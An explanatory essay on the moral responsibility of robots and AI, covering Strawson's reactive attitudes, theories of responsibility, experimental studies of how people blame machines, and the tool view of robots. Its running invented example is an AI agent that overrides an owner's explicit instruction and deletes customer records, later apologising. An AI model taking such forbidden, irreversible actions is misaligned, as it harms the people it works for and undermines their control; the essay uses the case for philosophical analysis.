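# Whether robots and AI systems should be blamed, praised or held responsible

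## What are reactive attitudes, and what choice do machines pose?

The debate over the moral responsibility of machines concerns whether robots and AI systems can deserve blame or praise for what they do, or whether the people and organisations that build, sell and use them must always answer for the results. Much of the philosophical discussion starts from what P. F. Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, called the *reactive attitudes*, which are responses such as resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt. People respond in these ways to the good will, ill will or indifference they see in someone's conduct, and in doing so they hold one another responsible. This practice developed among human beings. Some machines now act with little supervision, cause harm and produce apologies, and it is unclear whether the practice properly applies to them.

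An invented case shows the difficulty. The owner of a small firm sets an AI agent (an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools or a robot body) to work on her accounts and tells it not to touch the customer records. Overnight it deletes them, and the last backup is three months old. In the morning she finds a written apology from the agent, admitting that it disregarded a clear instruction and was at fault.

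Her frustration needs no defence, since even the weather can frustrate people. But resentment involves the thought that somebody has wronged her. She might resent the agent, the company that sold it, or the employee who gave it permission to delete files. She might also reproach herself for the backups. Each of these feelings is fitting only if its object really has the feature that the feeling attributes to it, as fear fits a thing that is dangerous. What owners actually feel in such cases is a separate, empirical question.

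### Strawson on resentment

Strawson was trying to settle a dispute about determinism and did not have machines in mind. Determinism is roughly the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including human action. The "optimists" held that blame and punishment are justified even if determinism is true, because they regulate behaviour effectively. The "pessimists" answered that an effective punishment may still be undeserved, and that deserving blame or punishment requires a freedom that determinism rules out. Strawson thought both sides had overlooked what people feel when they deal with one another directly.

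In his example, a man treads on my hand. If he does it by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but normally I would resent him only for the contempt. Similarly, I am grateful to someone who meant to do me good, and much less so, if at all, to someone whose plans benefited me only as a side effect. Both feelings depend on the quality of the other person's will, meaning the regard or disregard for others that the act expresses.

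Strawson never strictly defined a reactive attitude, and when Bennett tried to tighten the account, Strawson replied that it did not matter if no strict definition was possible. Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020) describes a reactive attitude as *x*'s reaction to what *x* perceives or believes about the quality of *y*'s will toward *z*. This formula covers the three forms Strawson described. The attitude is personal when *x* and *z* are the same person, like the owner's resentment on her own behalf. It is vicarious when *x* is an onlooker, like the indignation of a friend who hears what happened to her. It is self-directed when *x* and *y* are the same, like the guilt of the employee who granted the permissions. Hieronymi does not count frustration, relief or disappointment as reactive attitudes. The owner can therefore be frustrated with the agent without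 supposing anything about its will, but to resent it she has to treat a machine as *y*, with a will toward her.

The agent's apology is worded like an expression of a self-directed reactive attitude. For Strawson, to ask for forgiveness is partly to admit that one's act displayed an attitude others might properly resent, and partly to repudiate that attitude for the future. An apology in this sense requires that there was such an attitude and that there is now someone to disown it, and the wording alone doesn't establish either.

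We may stop resenting someone for two kinds of reason, which later philosophers named excuses and exemptions. Excuses such as "He didn't mean to", "he was pushed" and "they left him no alternative" show only that the injury did not express the ill will it seemed to, and we still regard the person as a responsible agent. Exemptions concern the agent rather than the act. Strawson's examples are people who are not themselves because of great strain or hypnosis and, more importantly, small children and people whose minds are deeply disordered. We no longer hold them, wholly or in part, to the ordinary demand for good will.

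Suppose the accounts software had displayed the customer records under the label "temporary files". For a human bookkeeper, that would be an excuse. Anyone who offers the same excuse for the agent has already treated it, perhaps without noticing, as something that could have been at fault. An engineer can report the label as the cause of a malfunction without implying this. To exempt the agent is to say that it is not the sort of thing that has regard or disregard for anybody, so the question of excuses never arises. Whether that is true of machines depends on whether they can act with good or ill will at all.

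Excuses belong to what Strawson called the participant stance, in which one deals with someone as a party to a relationship who can be resented, thanked and reasoned with. Exemptions push people towards the objective stance, in which the other becomes a case to manage, treat, train or avoid. This stance can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. If you regard someone wholly in this way, Strawson wrote, you may still talk or bargain with him, but "you cannot reason with him"; you can only pretend to. An owner who types an angry reply to the agent may be in this position. She can use the exchange to get better behaviour out of it, but she may only appear to be quarrelling with it.

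People can also take the objective stance towards normal adults, whether to escape the strains of involvement, to help with policy or out of curiosity. Strawson believed that they cannot keep it up for long. He thought that adopting it towards everyone was practically inconceivable and would leave people isolated. But his claim is about life among people, so it gives no reason to think that a wholly objective stance towards software would be hard to sustain or would isolate anyone.

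There are also positions between the two stances. Parents cannot fully take either one towards a young child, so they move between them. The balance shifts as the child grows, and what begins as a rehearsal of blame or thanks gradually becomes real blame or thanks. A machine might occupy a similar middle position, but the analogy is weaker than it looks. The parents' compromise makes sense because the child is already acquiring the capacity to hold these attitudes and to be the object of them, and somebody would have to show that an AI agent is acquiring it too.

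On Strawson's account, an agent is not exempt from blame just because its training caused its behaviour. People exempt a deluded man because he lacks something that personal relationships require, not because they have concluded that his behaviour was determined, as all behaviour might be. De Mesel (2022) recounts in *Taking the Straight Path* that Strawson later admitted a weakness in his wider case. In 1995 the philosopher Rajendra Prasad objected that determinism might by itself make resentment inappropriate, even where none of the familiar excuses or exemptions applied, and Strawson conceded that his argument was either invalid or question-begging. He then stated the conditions of responsible action directly: the person was under no overwhelming compulsion, had the means and the opportunity to act otherwise, knew what he was doing, was aware of other possibilities, and chose in the light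 of his beliefs, preferences and moral attitudes. He maintained that none of these conditions conflicts with the idea that every event has a cause. If he was right, the fact that training caused the deletion does not settle whether the agent was responsible, and the remaining questions are whether it knew what it was doing and had any moral attitudes to guide its choice.

For Strawson, indignation withdraws some good will from an offender, but we feel it because we still see him as a member of the moral community who has offended against its demands. If we regarded him purely as a problem of control, we would not be indignant, but we would also no longer be treating him as a member. Likewise, if the owner's resentment of the agent is sincere and not just venting, she has granted it a standing that she would never think of granting to a spreadsheet.

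### Three senses of "responsible"

An agent may be responsible in one sense but not in another. Gary Watson's essay "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) distinguished judging a person's virtues and vices, as revealed in thought and action, from holding that person to account. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that a complete theory needs three conceptions of responsibility. An act is *attributable* to an agent when it reflects the agent's values or judgements. An agent is *answerable* for an act when others can ask for its reasons, and *accountable* when others may blame it, sanction it or require it to repair the harm. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notice of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, the three conceptions are used to assess character, judgement and regard for others, respectively. He developed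 the scheme with "marginal" human agents in mind, people who have one of these but lack another and are therefore open to some responses but not others.

The first question is attributability. If the same model regularly overrides instructions that slow it down, the deletion was not a one-off, and the owner has some ground for calling the agent reckless. How much ground is debatable, because a lorry with worn brakes also has a stable disposition to cause accidents, and nobody thinks it careless. The obvious candidate for the difference is that the agent's conduct reflects a weighing of considerations in which the owner's instruction counted for too little.

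Answerability looks more promising, since the agent will produce a paragraph of reasons whenever its owner asks for one. But Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker under the same main title, argues that to be morally responsible for something is to be open in principle to a demand to justify it. "Why are you so short?" can only request an explanation, because a person's height does not rest on their judgement. The owner's "why did you delete them?" could request an explanation or demand a justification. A log of the agent's steps may explain the deletion completely, but it cannot justify the deletion unless the deletion rested on some assessment of reasons, and a paragraph composed afterwards does not prove that it did. The agent might still be answerable, because Smith does not require that it consciously reflected on its reasons or remembers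 them. It is enough that the agent had such reasons and could reasonably be expected to defend them.

Accountability requires the most of the machine. The agent has no money to compensate the owner, and it is far from clear what would count as a sanction against it. The company that sold the agent can pay, and can suffer if it does not. On Shoemaker's scheme, accountability also concerns regard, so the owner would have to find that the deletion showed a failure to take her and her customers seriously, not just a failure to follow an instruction.

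Smith denies that attributability, answerability and accountability are three kinds of responsibility. She argues that attributability without answerability is not responsibility, and that accountability is just answerability in cases where the agent has broken an obligation to others. Shoemaker thinks that something can reflect morally on agents even if they could not be asked to justify it. He gives the example of a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, though she judges him worthless. He says that her care shows who she is, but that it would be pointless to demand her reasons. Smith replies that the care does rest on reasons, which lie in a shared history, but she admits that she sees no rational way to settle the disagreement over such examples. If Shoemaker is right, the agent that made the deletion could be responsible in one sense but not another, so it could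 be reckless without being a fit object of resentment. On Smith's view, the deletion is open to moral criticism if it reflects the agent's own assessment of reasons. Otherwise, there is nothing to hold against the agent.

### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about whether to blame a machine often confuse three questions: whether it is a responsible agent in general, whether it is blameworthy for a particular act, such as deleting records, and whether blaming it would do any good.

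Philosophers routinely keep the first two apart. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes responsible agency, the standing of a normal moral agent, from the retrospective judgement of what someone has done. *Holding others responsible* similarly distinguishes regarding someone as a responsible agent from holding her responsible for particular conduct. Exemptions concern whether someone has that general standing, while excuses concern a particular act. A machine could therefore be a responsible agent and still be blameless for the deletion, if the records were mislabelled.

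Whether blame does any good is independent of both. A swindler who died last year is still blameworthy, even though reproaching him will change nothing. Scolding a puppy may work well, but the puppy isn't guilty of anything. If negative feedback after the deletion makes later versions of the agent more careful, that is a reason to give the feedback, but not evidence that the agent deserved it. Strawson made this point against the optimists, arguing that the usefulness of blame in regulating behaviour is "not even the right sort" of basis for the practice as people understand it.

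Not everyone reads Strawson as dismissing consequences. McGeer (2014) finds an avowedly consequentialist strand in his defence of responsibility. The text gives her some support, since Strawson allowed that people may have good reason to drop or modify a practice of blame once they find that it does not work as they believed, as Shoemaker (2020) points out in *Responsibility*. Usefulness therefore seems to belong among the reasons for or against having a custom of blaming machines, though it cannot show that a particular agent wronged a particular owner.

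### Does holding come before being?

Many theorists accept that someone is responsible for a thing if and only if it would be appropriate to hold them responsible for it, which Shoemaker calls a platitude. This leaves open which half explains the other. Before Strawson, the usual assumption was that people are responsible because they have free will or some other capacity, and that this is why others are right to hold them responsible. Several interpreters, including Shoemaker and Watson, think Strawson reversed this order. On their reading, someone is a responsible agent because it is appropriate to respond to them with resentment, gratitude and other reactive attitudes. Philosophers call the reversed view *response-dependent* and the older one *response-independent*.

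The standard objection to the reversal is that a whole society can be wrong about who is responsible. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whom Shoemaker (2017) discusses, imagine one world that does not hold women responsible and another that holds people with profound intellectual disabilities responsible. Both worlds would be mistaken, but a theory that bases responsibility on actual practice seems unable to account for that. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, make the same point about young children, who would not become responsible agents even if most people started to blame them. The usual reply is that responsibility depends on which responses are *fitting*, and an entire society can misjudge which ones are.

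Scholars also dispute whether Strawson ever held the response-dependent view. Alvarez challenges that reading in *P. F. Strawson, Moral Theories and 'The Problem of Blame'*. De Mesel argues from Strawson's later writings that the reactive attitudes explain why people have a concept of responsibility at all. They have it because they care about the quality of will with which others act. On this reading, the conditions for applying the concept are the familiar ones of knowledge, opportunity and choice. Someone who follows De Mesel can give resentment a central place in human life and still ask whether an AI agent knew what it was doing.

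Suppose a survey finds that nine in ten people blame the agent for the deleted records. For a response-independent theorist, the result is a fact about the respondents. Their reactions may be a fair guide to who is responsible, but the verdict depends on the agent's control and knowledge, and if it lacked these, the nine in ten are wrong. On a crude response-dependent view, where counting heads is enough, the survey would be close to decisive. The more careful version, which also requires that the blame be fitting, falls between the two. Oimann and Tollon suggest that a theorist of this kind can use data on how people blame to work out the rules by which they apply the concept of responsibility, whereas a response-independent theorist would want the concept clear before looking at any data.

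The same division appears in the debate on *responsibility gaps*, cases in which a machine does harm and neither it nor any person can fairly be held responsible. Oimann and Tollon sorted seven authors from that literature by their vocabulary. Those who believed in gaps reasoned from capacities such as autonomy and control, and none was found to combine a belief in gaps with a response-dependent view. Sorting seven authors by their choice of words can only suggest a pattern, but the connection makes sense. If responsibility requires control, and neither the machine nor any person had enough of it, then neither can fairly be held responsible.

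The dispute over priority matters less here than its prominence suggests. Once response-dependent theorists bring in fittingness, they must explain what makes resentment fit. If they follow Strawson, they will point to the quality of the other's will, and so to what the agent is like, which is where their opponents began. The two views still differ on how machines could come to be responsible. If fitting responses partly make responsibility what it is, a long history of living with artificial agents might change the practice enough to include some of them. Strawson himself thought that the framework of attitudes as a whole needs no outside justification, but that there is "endless room" for criticism and modification within it. On the response-independent view, only a change in the machines, not in human feeling, could have that effect.

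### Four stances towards the agent

The owner has four broad options. On the tool view, the agent is an instrument, like the accounts software it was running, and people and organisations bear all responsibility for the lost records. She should direct her resentment at the vendor if the product was unsafe, or at the employee if he was careless with permissions, and she may be partly to blame herself. The tool view treats the agent's apology as mere output, though she may find it annoying.

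She could instead regard the agent as responsible. On that view, it owes her reasons, she may resent it for what it did, and she can accept or refuse its apology. Blaming the agent does not excuse the company, just as blaming a dishonest clerk does not excuse a manager who ignored warnings about him.

Treating the agent as an object of management means extending the objective stance to it. She asks how it is likely to behave, restricts its access, has it retrained, or stops using it, and she bears it no grudge. In practice this is close to the tool view, and the two combine easily. But the tool view is a claim about where responsibility lies, while management is a way of dealing with something whose conduct needs watching, and a person can adopt it without deciding who, if anyone, is to blame. It can also leave room for some participant feeling, since Strawson thought that the two stances,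 though profoundly opposed, can be present in the same situation.

Lastly, she might respond to the agent with a new kind of attitude, made for machines and distinct from both resentment and management, as some philosophers now propose. This appeals to anyone who finds resentment excessive but doesn't think retraining is enough. But resentment is a response to ill will or indifference, and those who favour a new attitude have to say what in the agent's conduct it would be a response to.

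## Do people already blame machines?

Philosophers have mostly assumed that people would find it absurd to blame a robot, as Stuart and Kneer note in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021). Robert Sparrow, for example, wrote in 2007 that people typically baulk at the idea that a machine could be morally responsible for a death. Psychologists have tested whether people actually respond this way.

The experiment closest to the owner's situation is an early one by Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*. Forty undergraduates, one at a time, met a humanoid robot called Robovie, which spent about 15 minutes shaking hands, showing the student a bonsai tree and making small talk. Each student then went on a scavenger hunt, with a $20 prize for identifying seven items in two minutes. The researchers had made the game easy enough for everyone to win, but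 Robovie announced that the student had found only five items and would get nothing. When students objected, Time reported, it gave replies such as "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that."

According to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), most of the students argued with the robot, Robovie, and some accused it of lying or cheating. In a 50-minute interview afterwards, 65 per cent held it at least somewhat morally accountable. The students held Robovie less accountable than they would hold a person who did the same thing, but more accountable than a vending machine that failed to give change.

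A student who says "I counted seven" may only want to correct a mistake in the score, whereas one who accuses the robot of lying is blaming it for intending to deceive. *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) therefore classifies objections that accuse the robot separately from those that do not. Robovie appeared autonomous, but a hidden researcher was controlling its speech and movements. The students who accused it of lying were being misled, but by the researcher.

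Arnold and Scheutz complained in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* (2017) that much research on robot ethics still relied on short, one-on-one encounters, and they called for studies that follow relationships over time. The owner may have worked with her agent for months before it deleted anything, so a fifteen-minute encounter with an unfamiliar machine is a poor guide to how she would feel.

### Robots in moral dilemmas

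Many later studies replace the encounter with a short written story, or vignette, so that researchers can swap a human for a machine and change nothing else. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill several people and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill only one. In two online experiments with 316 participants in total, people expected a robot to divert the trolley more than they expected a human to, and they blamed the robot more than the human if it did not. They blamed a human more for diverting the trolley than for doing nothing.

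A follow-up study in 2016 compared a human with a humanoid robot, a mechanical robot on wheels and an AI system in a box. Stuart and Kneer report that participants blamed the humanoid robot about as much as the human, but blamed the less humanlike machines more than the human for failing to sacrifice the one. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) moved the dilemma to a missile strike, where the decision was made by a human, an autonomous drone or an AI system controlling a drone. Participants thought the same decision equally wrong whoever made it, but they justified it differently. Malle and colleagues suggest that people less readily see a machine as part of a social structure. A human in the armed forces has orders and superiors, which can count in his defence, but people may not extend that defence to a drone.

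In several of these experiments, roughly 60 to 70 per cent of participants were comfortable placing any blame on an artificial agent. A similar share, 65 per cent, held Robovie accountable, although the questions were quite different. Around a third of participants behaved as Sparrow predicted.

People do not seem to blame machines consistently more or consistently less than humans. Someone who thinks a robot ought to calculate will blame it for failing to, but will forgive the same failure in a frightened human. Results on automated driving also depend on how people judge the human driver. Stuart and Kneer describe two studies, one by Liu and Du and one by Hong, in which people blamed an AI driver more than a human driver. Liu and Du suggest that harm from a machine arouses stronger negative feelings. Hong attributes the difference to respondents identifying with the human driver and forgiving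 him a little. Either effect could lead people to blame the machine more even if they did not think it had driven worse.

Shank and colleagues, by contrast, used cases modelled on real events, such as a bot that posted hate speech, and people typically found the AI less at fault than the human involved. In some versions, that human was supervising the system or acting on its recommendation. People sympathise less with someone in that position than with a driver in a crash, because they think he should have stopped the machine. This may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results, though the studies also differed in many other ways.

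### A reckless robot

Stuart and Kneer suspected that people blame machines because they attribute guilty states of mind to them. They analysed the answers of 513 participants in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is either an employee, a subcontracting company or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions". Jarvis either knows about the pollution or does not. Then either a dry season leaves many people seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers.

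Participants rated how wrong the act was and how much blame Jarvis deserved on seven-point scales. Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot had no detectable effect on wrongness ratings. It had a small effect on blame, but knowledge had a much larger one. Partial eta squared, a measure of how much variation a factor accounts for after setting aside the other factors' share, was 0.219 for knowledge and 0.038 for the kind of agent.

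This fits Strawson's account of excuses rather well. Ignorance at least partly excuses a human farm manager, and respondents let it excuse the robot too, so they were not exempting the robot altogether. They also did not think Jarvis was malicious. Even when Jarvis knew about the pollution, average agreement that Jarvis "wanted" it was below the midpoint for all three kinds of agent. If respondents saw any bad quality of will in the robot, it was closer to indifference than to ill will.

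But the story stated that the robot knew, so a respondent who agreed that "Jarvis knew" may have just remembered the text. To find out whether people meant it literally, Stuart and Kneer asked them to rate four statements side by side: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. If people thought that robots know things only in a manner of speaking, they should have preferred the cautious wordings for the robot. They did not, and Stuart and Kneer concluded that people really do attribute knowledge to it. The test is fairly weak, since nobody had to choose between the statements, and someone who thinks of the robot as an elaborate database could agree with all four.

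Surprisingly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, whereas people often blame a human more when a risky act ends in harm. Stuart and Kneer call this the *inverse outcome effect*. They suggest that once there are victims, people look for a human who can answer for the damage, and therefore play down the robot's guilt. The evidence is weak. The drop was statistically significant only when the robot knew of the danger, and then barely (p = .047). Participants rated only the robot, Jarvis, so the experiment cannot show that they shifted the blame to the company that employed it. In Hong's study of drivers, by contrast, the extra blame for the AI driver grew with the harm.

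If the effect is real, it could matter for machines that learn from user feedback, because users who scold a machine less after a disaster than after a lucky escape would be teaching it the wrong lesson.

### A war crime in three countries

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, based their vignette on a thought experiment by Sparrow. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. The pilot is either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". The 307 participants (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany) answered in their own languages. They rated how wrong the bombing was and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were for it.

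Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions, but held EMEX2 less morally responsible than Woods. Cohen's *d* (the gap between two averages relative to the spread of the answers) was 0.62 in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany; 0.8 conventionally counts as large. They still held EMEX2 responsible to some degree, with an average rating significantly above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not significantly different from it in Japan.

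In all three countries, people held the general more responsible for sending EMEX2 than for sending Woods (*d* between 0.58 and 0.73), which offset much of the difference between the two pilots. The average for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the versions. Respondents may have assigned a set total of responsibility for the crime and shifted some of it from the pilot to the general when the pilot was a machine. However, the absence of a significant difference does not prove that the totals were equal.

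Kneer and Christen think the result supports what John Danaher called a *retribution gap*, in which people want someone punished for harm caused by a machine, but no one is a fit target. But they asked participants about responsibility, not punishment. They also caution that the three countries they studied are all educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, so agreement among them is weak evidence about the rest of the world.

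### Does blaming the machine let people off?

Kneer and Christen write that people partly excuse humans higher up the chain of command who work with an autonomous system, which worries them. But their respondents held the general more responsible when he sent a machine than when he sent a human pilot. Another of their comparisons gives the worry a better basis. People held the general who sent the machine, EMEX2, less responsible than they held the human pilot, Woods, for dropping the bomb himself. If an air force replaces its pilots with machines, it removes the people who would have received most of the blame, and its generals receive only some of that blame instead.

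Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, studied the same worry with real money. In 2019 they had 149 participants at a German university solve ten visual puzzles. Each participant then decided whether a bonus for someone else would depend on their own answers or on those of a delegate. For 76 of them the delegate was another participant, and for 73 it was an algorithm, which the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. Participants could add up to €4 to the pay of whoever had made this decision on their behalf, or take up to €4 away. They set the amounts in advance for every combination of decision and outcome. These were the average adjustments, converted into euros:

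| Available delegate | Outcome | Decider used own answers | Decider delegated | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Success | +2.03 | +2.09 | .720 |
| Human | Failure | +0.73 | +0.83 | .559 |
| Machine | Success | +2.38 | +2.70 | .106 |
| Machine | Failure | +0.85 | +1.30 | .041 |

Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than by delegating to other people. "Avoiding punishment" here means getting a bigger tip, because on average participants tipped even the people whose decisions had cost them the bonus. After a failure, deciders who had used the machine got about 44 cents more than those who had relied on themselves, while those who had used a human delegate got about 10 cents more. Only the larger gap was statistically significant. The conclusion depends on the two gaps being different, but the researchers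 report no test of that difference. Deciders who had used the machine also got about 32 cents more after a success, so perhaps participants just approved of using it.

Delegators do not seem to have exploited the advantage, if there was one. About 56 per cent delegated when a machine was available and 46 per cent when a human was, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nobody could fine the algorithm, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether blame shifted to the machine or disappeared.

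Other findings are mixed. Stuart and Kneer cite earlier research in which people who put more blame on an AI system put less on its owners, users or designers. Feier and colleagues review studies in which people found less fault with a human who monitored an AI than with one who worked alone. They also describe an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which players made a joint decision with either a machine or another person about how to divide money. Players felt about as responsible and guilty with a machine as with a person.

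Studies disagree partly because some compare a person who works with a machine to someone who acts alone, while others compare them to someone who works with another human. A person can share blame with a machine, but the machine takes less of it than a human subordinate would. If so, the employee who gave the agent its permissions may be blamed less than if he had deleted the records himself, but more than if he had handed the job to a careless colleague. The puzzle experiment does not fit this pattern, because relying on another human gave people no significant protection. But those other humans were hardly subordinates, since they were strangers who had finished their puzzles before anyone decided to rely on them.

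### What does a blame rating measure?

Someone who gives a machine a high score on a blame scale may think that it acted badly and deserves reproach. They may mean only that it caused the harm, as when people blame a traffic jam for making them late. Or they may be angry with the manufacturer and have nowhere else to record it.

Causation alone cannot explain the results, because blame for robots also varies with considerations that bear on moral blame between people. The robot in the potato field spreads the same fertiliser whether or not it knows about the pollution, yet its knowledge makes a large difference to how much people blame it. Kneer and Christen asked about causal responsibility just before moral responsibility so that people would keep the two apart, and the average answers differed. When Voiklis and colleagues asked people in a 2016 study to justify their blame, they cited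 the agent's thoughts, intentions and capacity to choose, for both robots and humans. Another study that Stuart and Kneer review found that people blamed a robot more when it seemed to fail through lack of effort than when it seemed to lack the ability.

Anger at the maker is harder to rule out. Participants in the fertiliser study were asked only about Jarvis, and those in the bombing study were asked about the general but not about the company that built EMEX2. A respondent who thinks somebody must answer for the soldiers' deaths may give the machine a higher rating because the manufacturer isn't an option. Robovie's students were in a similar position during the game, because the experimenter had left the room and they could argue only with the robot. Researchers could check for this by asking about the maker too and seeing whether the machine's rating falls.

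Low scores are ambiguous as well. One respondent may give the robot the minimum because it did nothing wrong, and another because blaming a robot makes no sense to her. In Strawson's terms, the scale does not distinguish an excuse from an exemption. Averages add to the ambiguity, because a mean near the middle could come from a population that blames the machine moderately, or from one in which most people blame it heavily and the rest reject the idea. Such a split is quite plausible, since about a third of participants in the earlier studies refused to blame the machine. For the same reason, we can conclude little from whether EMEX2 scored above or below the midpoint of a scale that starts at "not responsible at all".

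Some philosophers think that blame can be an unemotional judgement that someone deserves a poor moral mark, while those who follow Strawson connect it with felt indignation or resentment. The ratings in the vignette studies record only the judgement. Their participants had lost nothing and had no relationship with Jarvis or EMEX2. Only Robovie's students were responding to a machine that had, as far as they knew, just cheated them, and nobody in any of these experiments faced an AI agent like the owner's.

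### The robot's apparent identity

People may also blame a machine for reasons that have little to do with its conduct. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, argue that a robot's apparent gender and social role affect who people think should apologise and make repairs after an error. They report no new experiment and rely on earlier ones. In one, male participants preferred an apologetic voice assistant when it sounded female rather than male. In another, male participants liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands, but not female robots that did the same.

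They worry that people will criticize a "female" machine for stepping out of a subservient role and will carry the habit over to women. This remains a conjecture, because the gender studies they cite measured liking and preference, not blame. It is also unclear how a machine's independence affects blame. In one study they describe, people blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as its human partner, and a non-autonomous one about as much as the surrounding circumstances. In another, people assigned more responsibility to partners that seemed to have *less* agency.

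### From what people do to what they ought to do

Public blame of AI systems might be informative even when it is misplaced. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion article in *PNAS*, Killoran and Park (2026) accept that AI systems cannot be responsible, because they lack the capacity for intention, moral understanding and repair. But they think institutions lose information when they dismiss public blame as scapegoating. People who say they do not know how a system works are pointing to a lack of transparency, and those who say they could not change its decision are pointing to a lack of human oversight. Those who say the system should never have allowed something to happen are reporting that it crossed a moral line.

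The main example is a 2023 lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families allege that the company used an algorithm to deny care that doctors had approved. UnitedHealth replies that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. A relative who blames the algorithm may be wrong about who is responsible but still right that she never found a person who would listen to her.

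This seems a sensible way to read complaints, provided that institutions allow for distortion. A humanlike body may change how much blame a machine gets for the same failure, and Stedtler and Leventi conjecture that a female voice may too. Companies choose these features. Kneer and Christen warn that people with bad motives could deliberately direct blame towards machines to protect themselves, so a company that hears customers cursing its software should not conclude that its managers are not at fault.

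Stuart and Kneer suspect that people are mistaken to blame machines, and trace the mistake to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*, the habit of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Saying that a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes is convenient shorthand, but someone who comes to think that the car literally has wants and knowledge will blame it as they would any other knowing agent. People also attribute minds to one another quickly and without argument, so forming the belief this way does not prove it false, but blame based on the belief is justified only if the belief itself is justified.

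Respondents judged that an agent deserves more blame if it knew of a danger and went ahead than if it did not know, and most people would accept that rule for any agent. Jarvis knew because Stuart and Kneer wrote the story that way. The owner has only a log and an apology as evidence, so to apply the same rule she would have to find out whether her agent knew anything at all.

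## Should robots be treated as mere tools?

On the tool view, the owner can skip that enquiry and turn to the vendor and the employee, who can compensate her or do better next time. Blaming the agent as well would add nothing, and it might help the people involved avoid blame. This holds even if the machine is complex or unpredictable, just as a carmaker is responsible for bad brakes even if none of its engineers foresaw the fault.

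The view that robots are mere tools rests on the *instrumental theory* of technology. Gunkel explains in *The Rights of Machines* that this theory treats every machine, however sophisticated, as a means to human ends. It therefore counts a machine as neither a moral agent, which can do wrong, nor a moral patient, which can be wronged. Gunkel considers this the default position but criticizes it.

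The tool view can mean that machines are only tools, that engineers should build them so that they remain tools, or that people should speak of them as tools whatever they are like. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. If machines could never be more than tools, for instance, nobody would need to tell engineers to keep them that way.

### Bryson's "servants you own"

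The tool view's most notorious slogan is the title of a paper by the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). Bryson argued that people should build, market and legally treat robots as slaves, not as companions of equal standing. By "slaves" she meant "servants you own". She claimed that having servants is good as long as nobody is dehumanised, that a robot can be a servant without being a person, that people may rightly own robots, and that it would be wrong to let them think their robots are persons. She defined a robot as any artificial entity that turns perception into action in the real world, including a digital assistant that only talks, so the accounts agent would probably count as one.

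Bryson's main premise is that robots exist only because people decided to make them. People set a robot's goals directly, or indirectly by specifying its intelligence or how it will acquire that intelligence. Responsibility therefore stays with people, as it does for any other tool. Damage is normally the operator's fault, or the manufacturer's if the product was badly made. She saw no more technological reason to expect moral agency from an autonomous gun than from a dishwasher.

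She also compared blaming a military robot to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the Iraqi prison where American soldiers abused detainees, as "bad apples". She wrote that some of the privates may have been culpable, but that ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command. The comparison is awkward for her because the privates were responsible agents, and blaming them need not excuse their superiors. Someone could likewise argue that blaming a robot need not excuse its makers.

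Much of Bryson's chapter is about design. She thought that builders have a duty to make robots to which their owners have no obligations. A robot should have a mass-produced body and a continuous backup of its memory, so that nobody would hesitate to save a person rather than a robot from a burning building. It should not look human if that can be avoided, and its owner should have access to the underlying program. She suggested that people who dislike the idea of having any servant at home think of the robot as an extension of their own minds.

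Bryson chose the title because almost nobody had read her earlier papers on the subject. In *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, she recalled thinking "Third time lucky". She had assumed everyone agreed that no human may be a slave, so the word "slave" would plainly mark robots as not human. Bryson (2015), in *Clones should not be slaves*, admitted that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history, and said she had dropped the line from her talks. In 2021 she added that the metaphor might now seem insane, though electrical engineers had long called components "master" and "slave". She gave up the word but still argued that people will own whatever they manufacture, so they should not manufacture anything that it would be wrong to own.

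### The principles of robotics

In September 2010 two British research councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, invited a group of experts to a retreat on robotics. The group wrote five rules, which appeared online in 2011 and in a journal as Boden, Bryson and colleagues' *Principles of robotics* (2017). The group rejected the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws, which tell robots how to behave, because real laws have to address the people who design and use robots. Its rules state that robots are tools, products and manufactured artefacts, and that "humans, not robots, are responsible agents".

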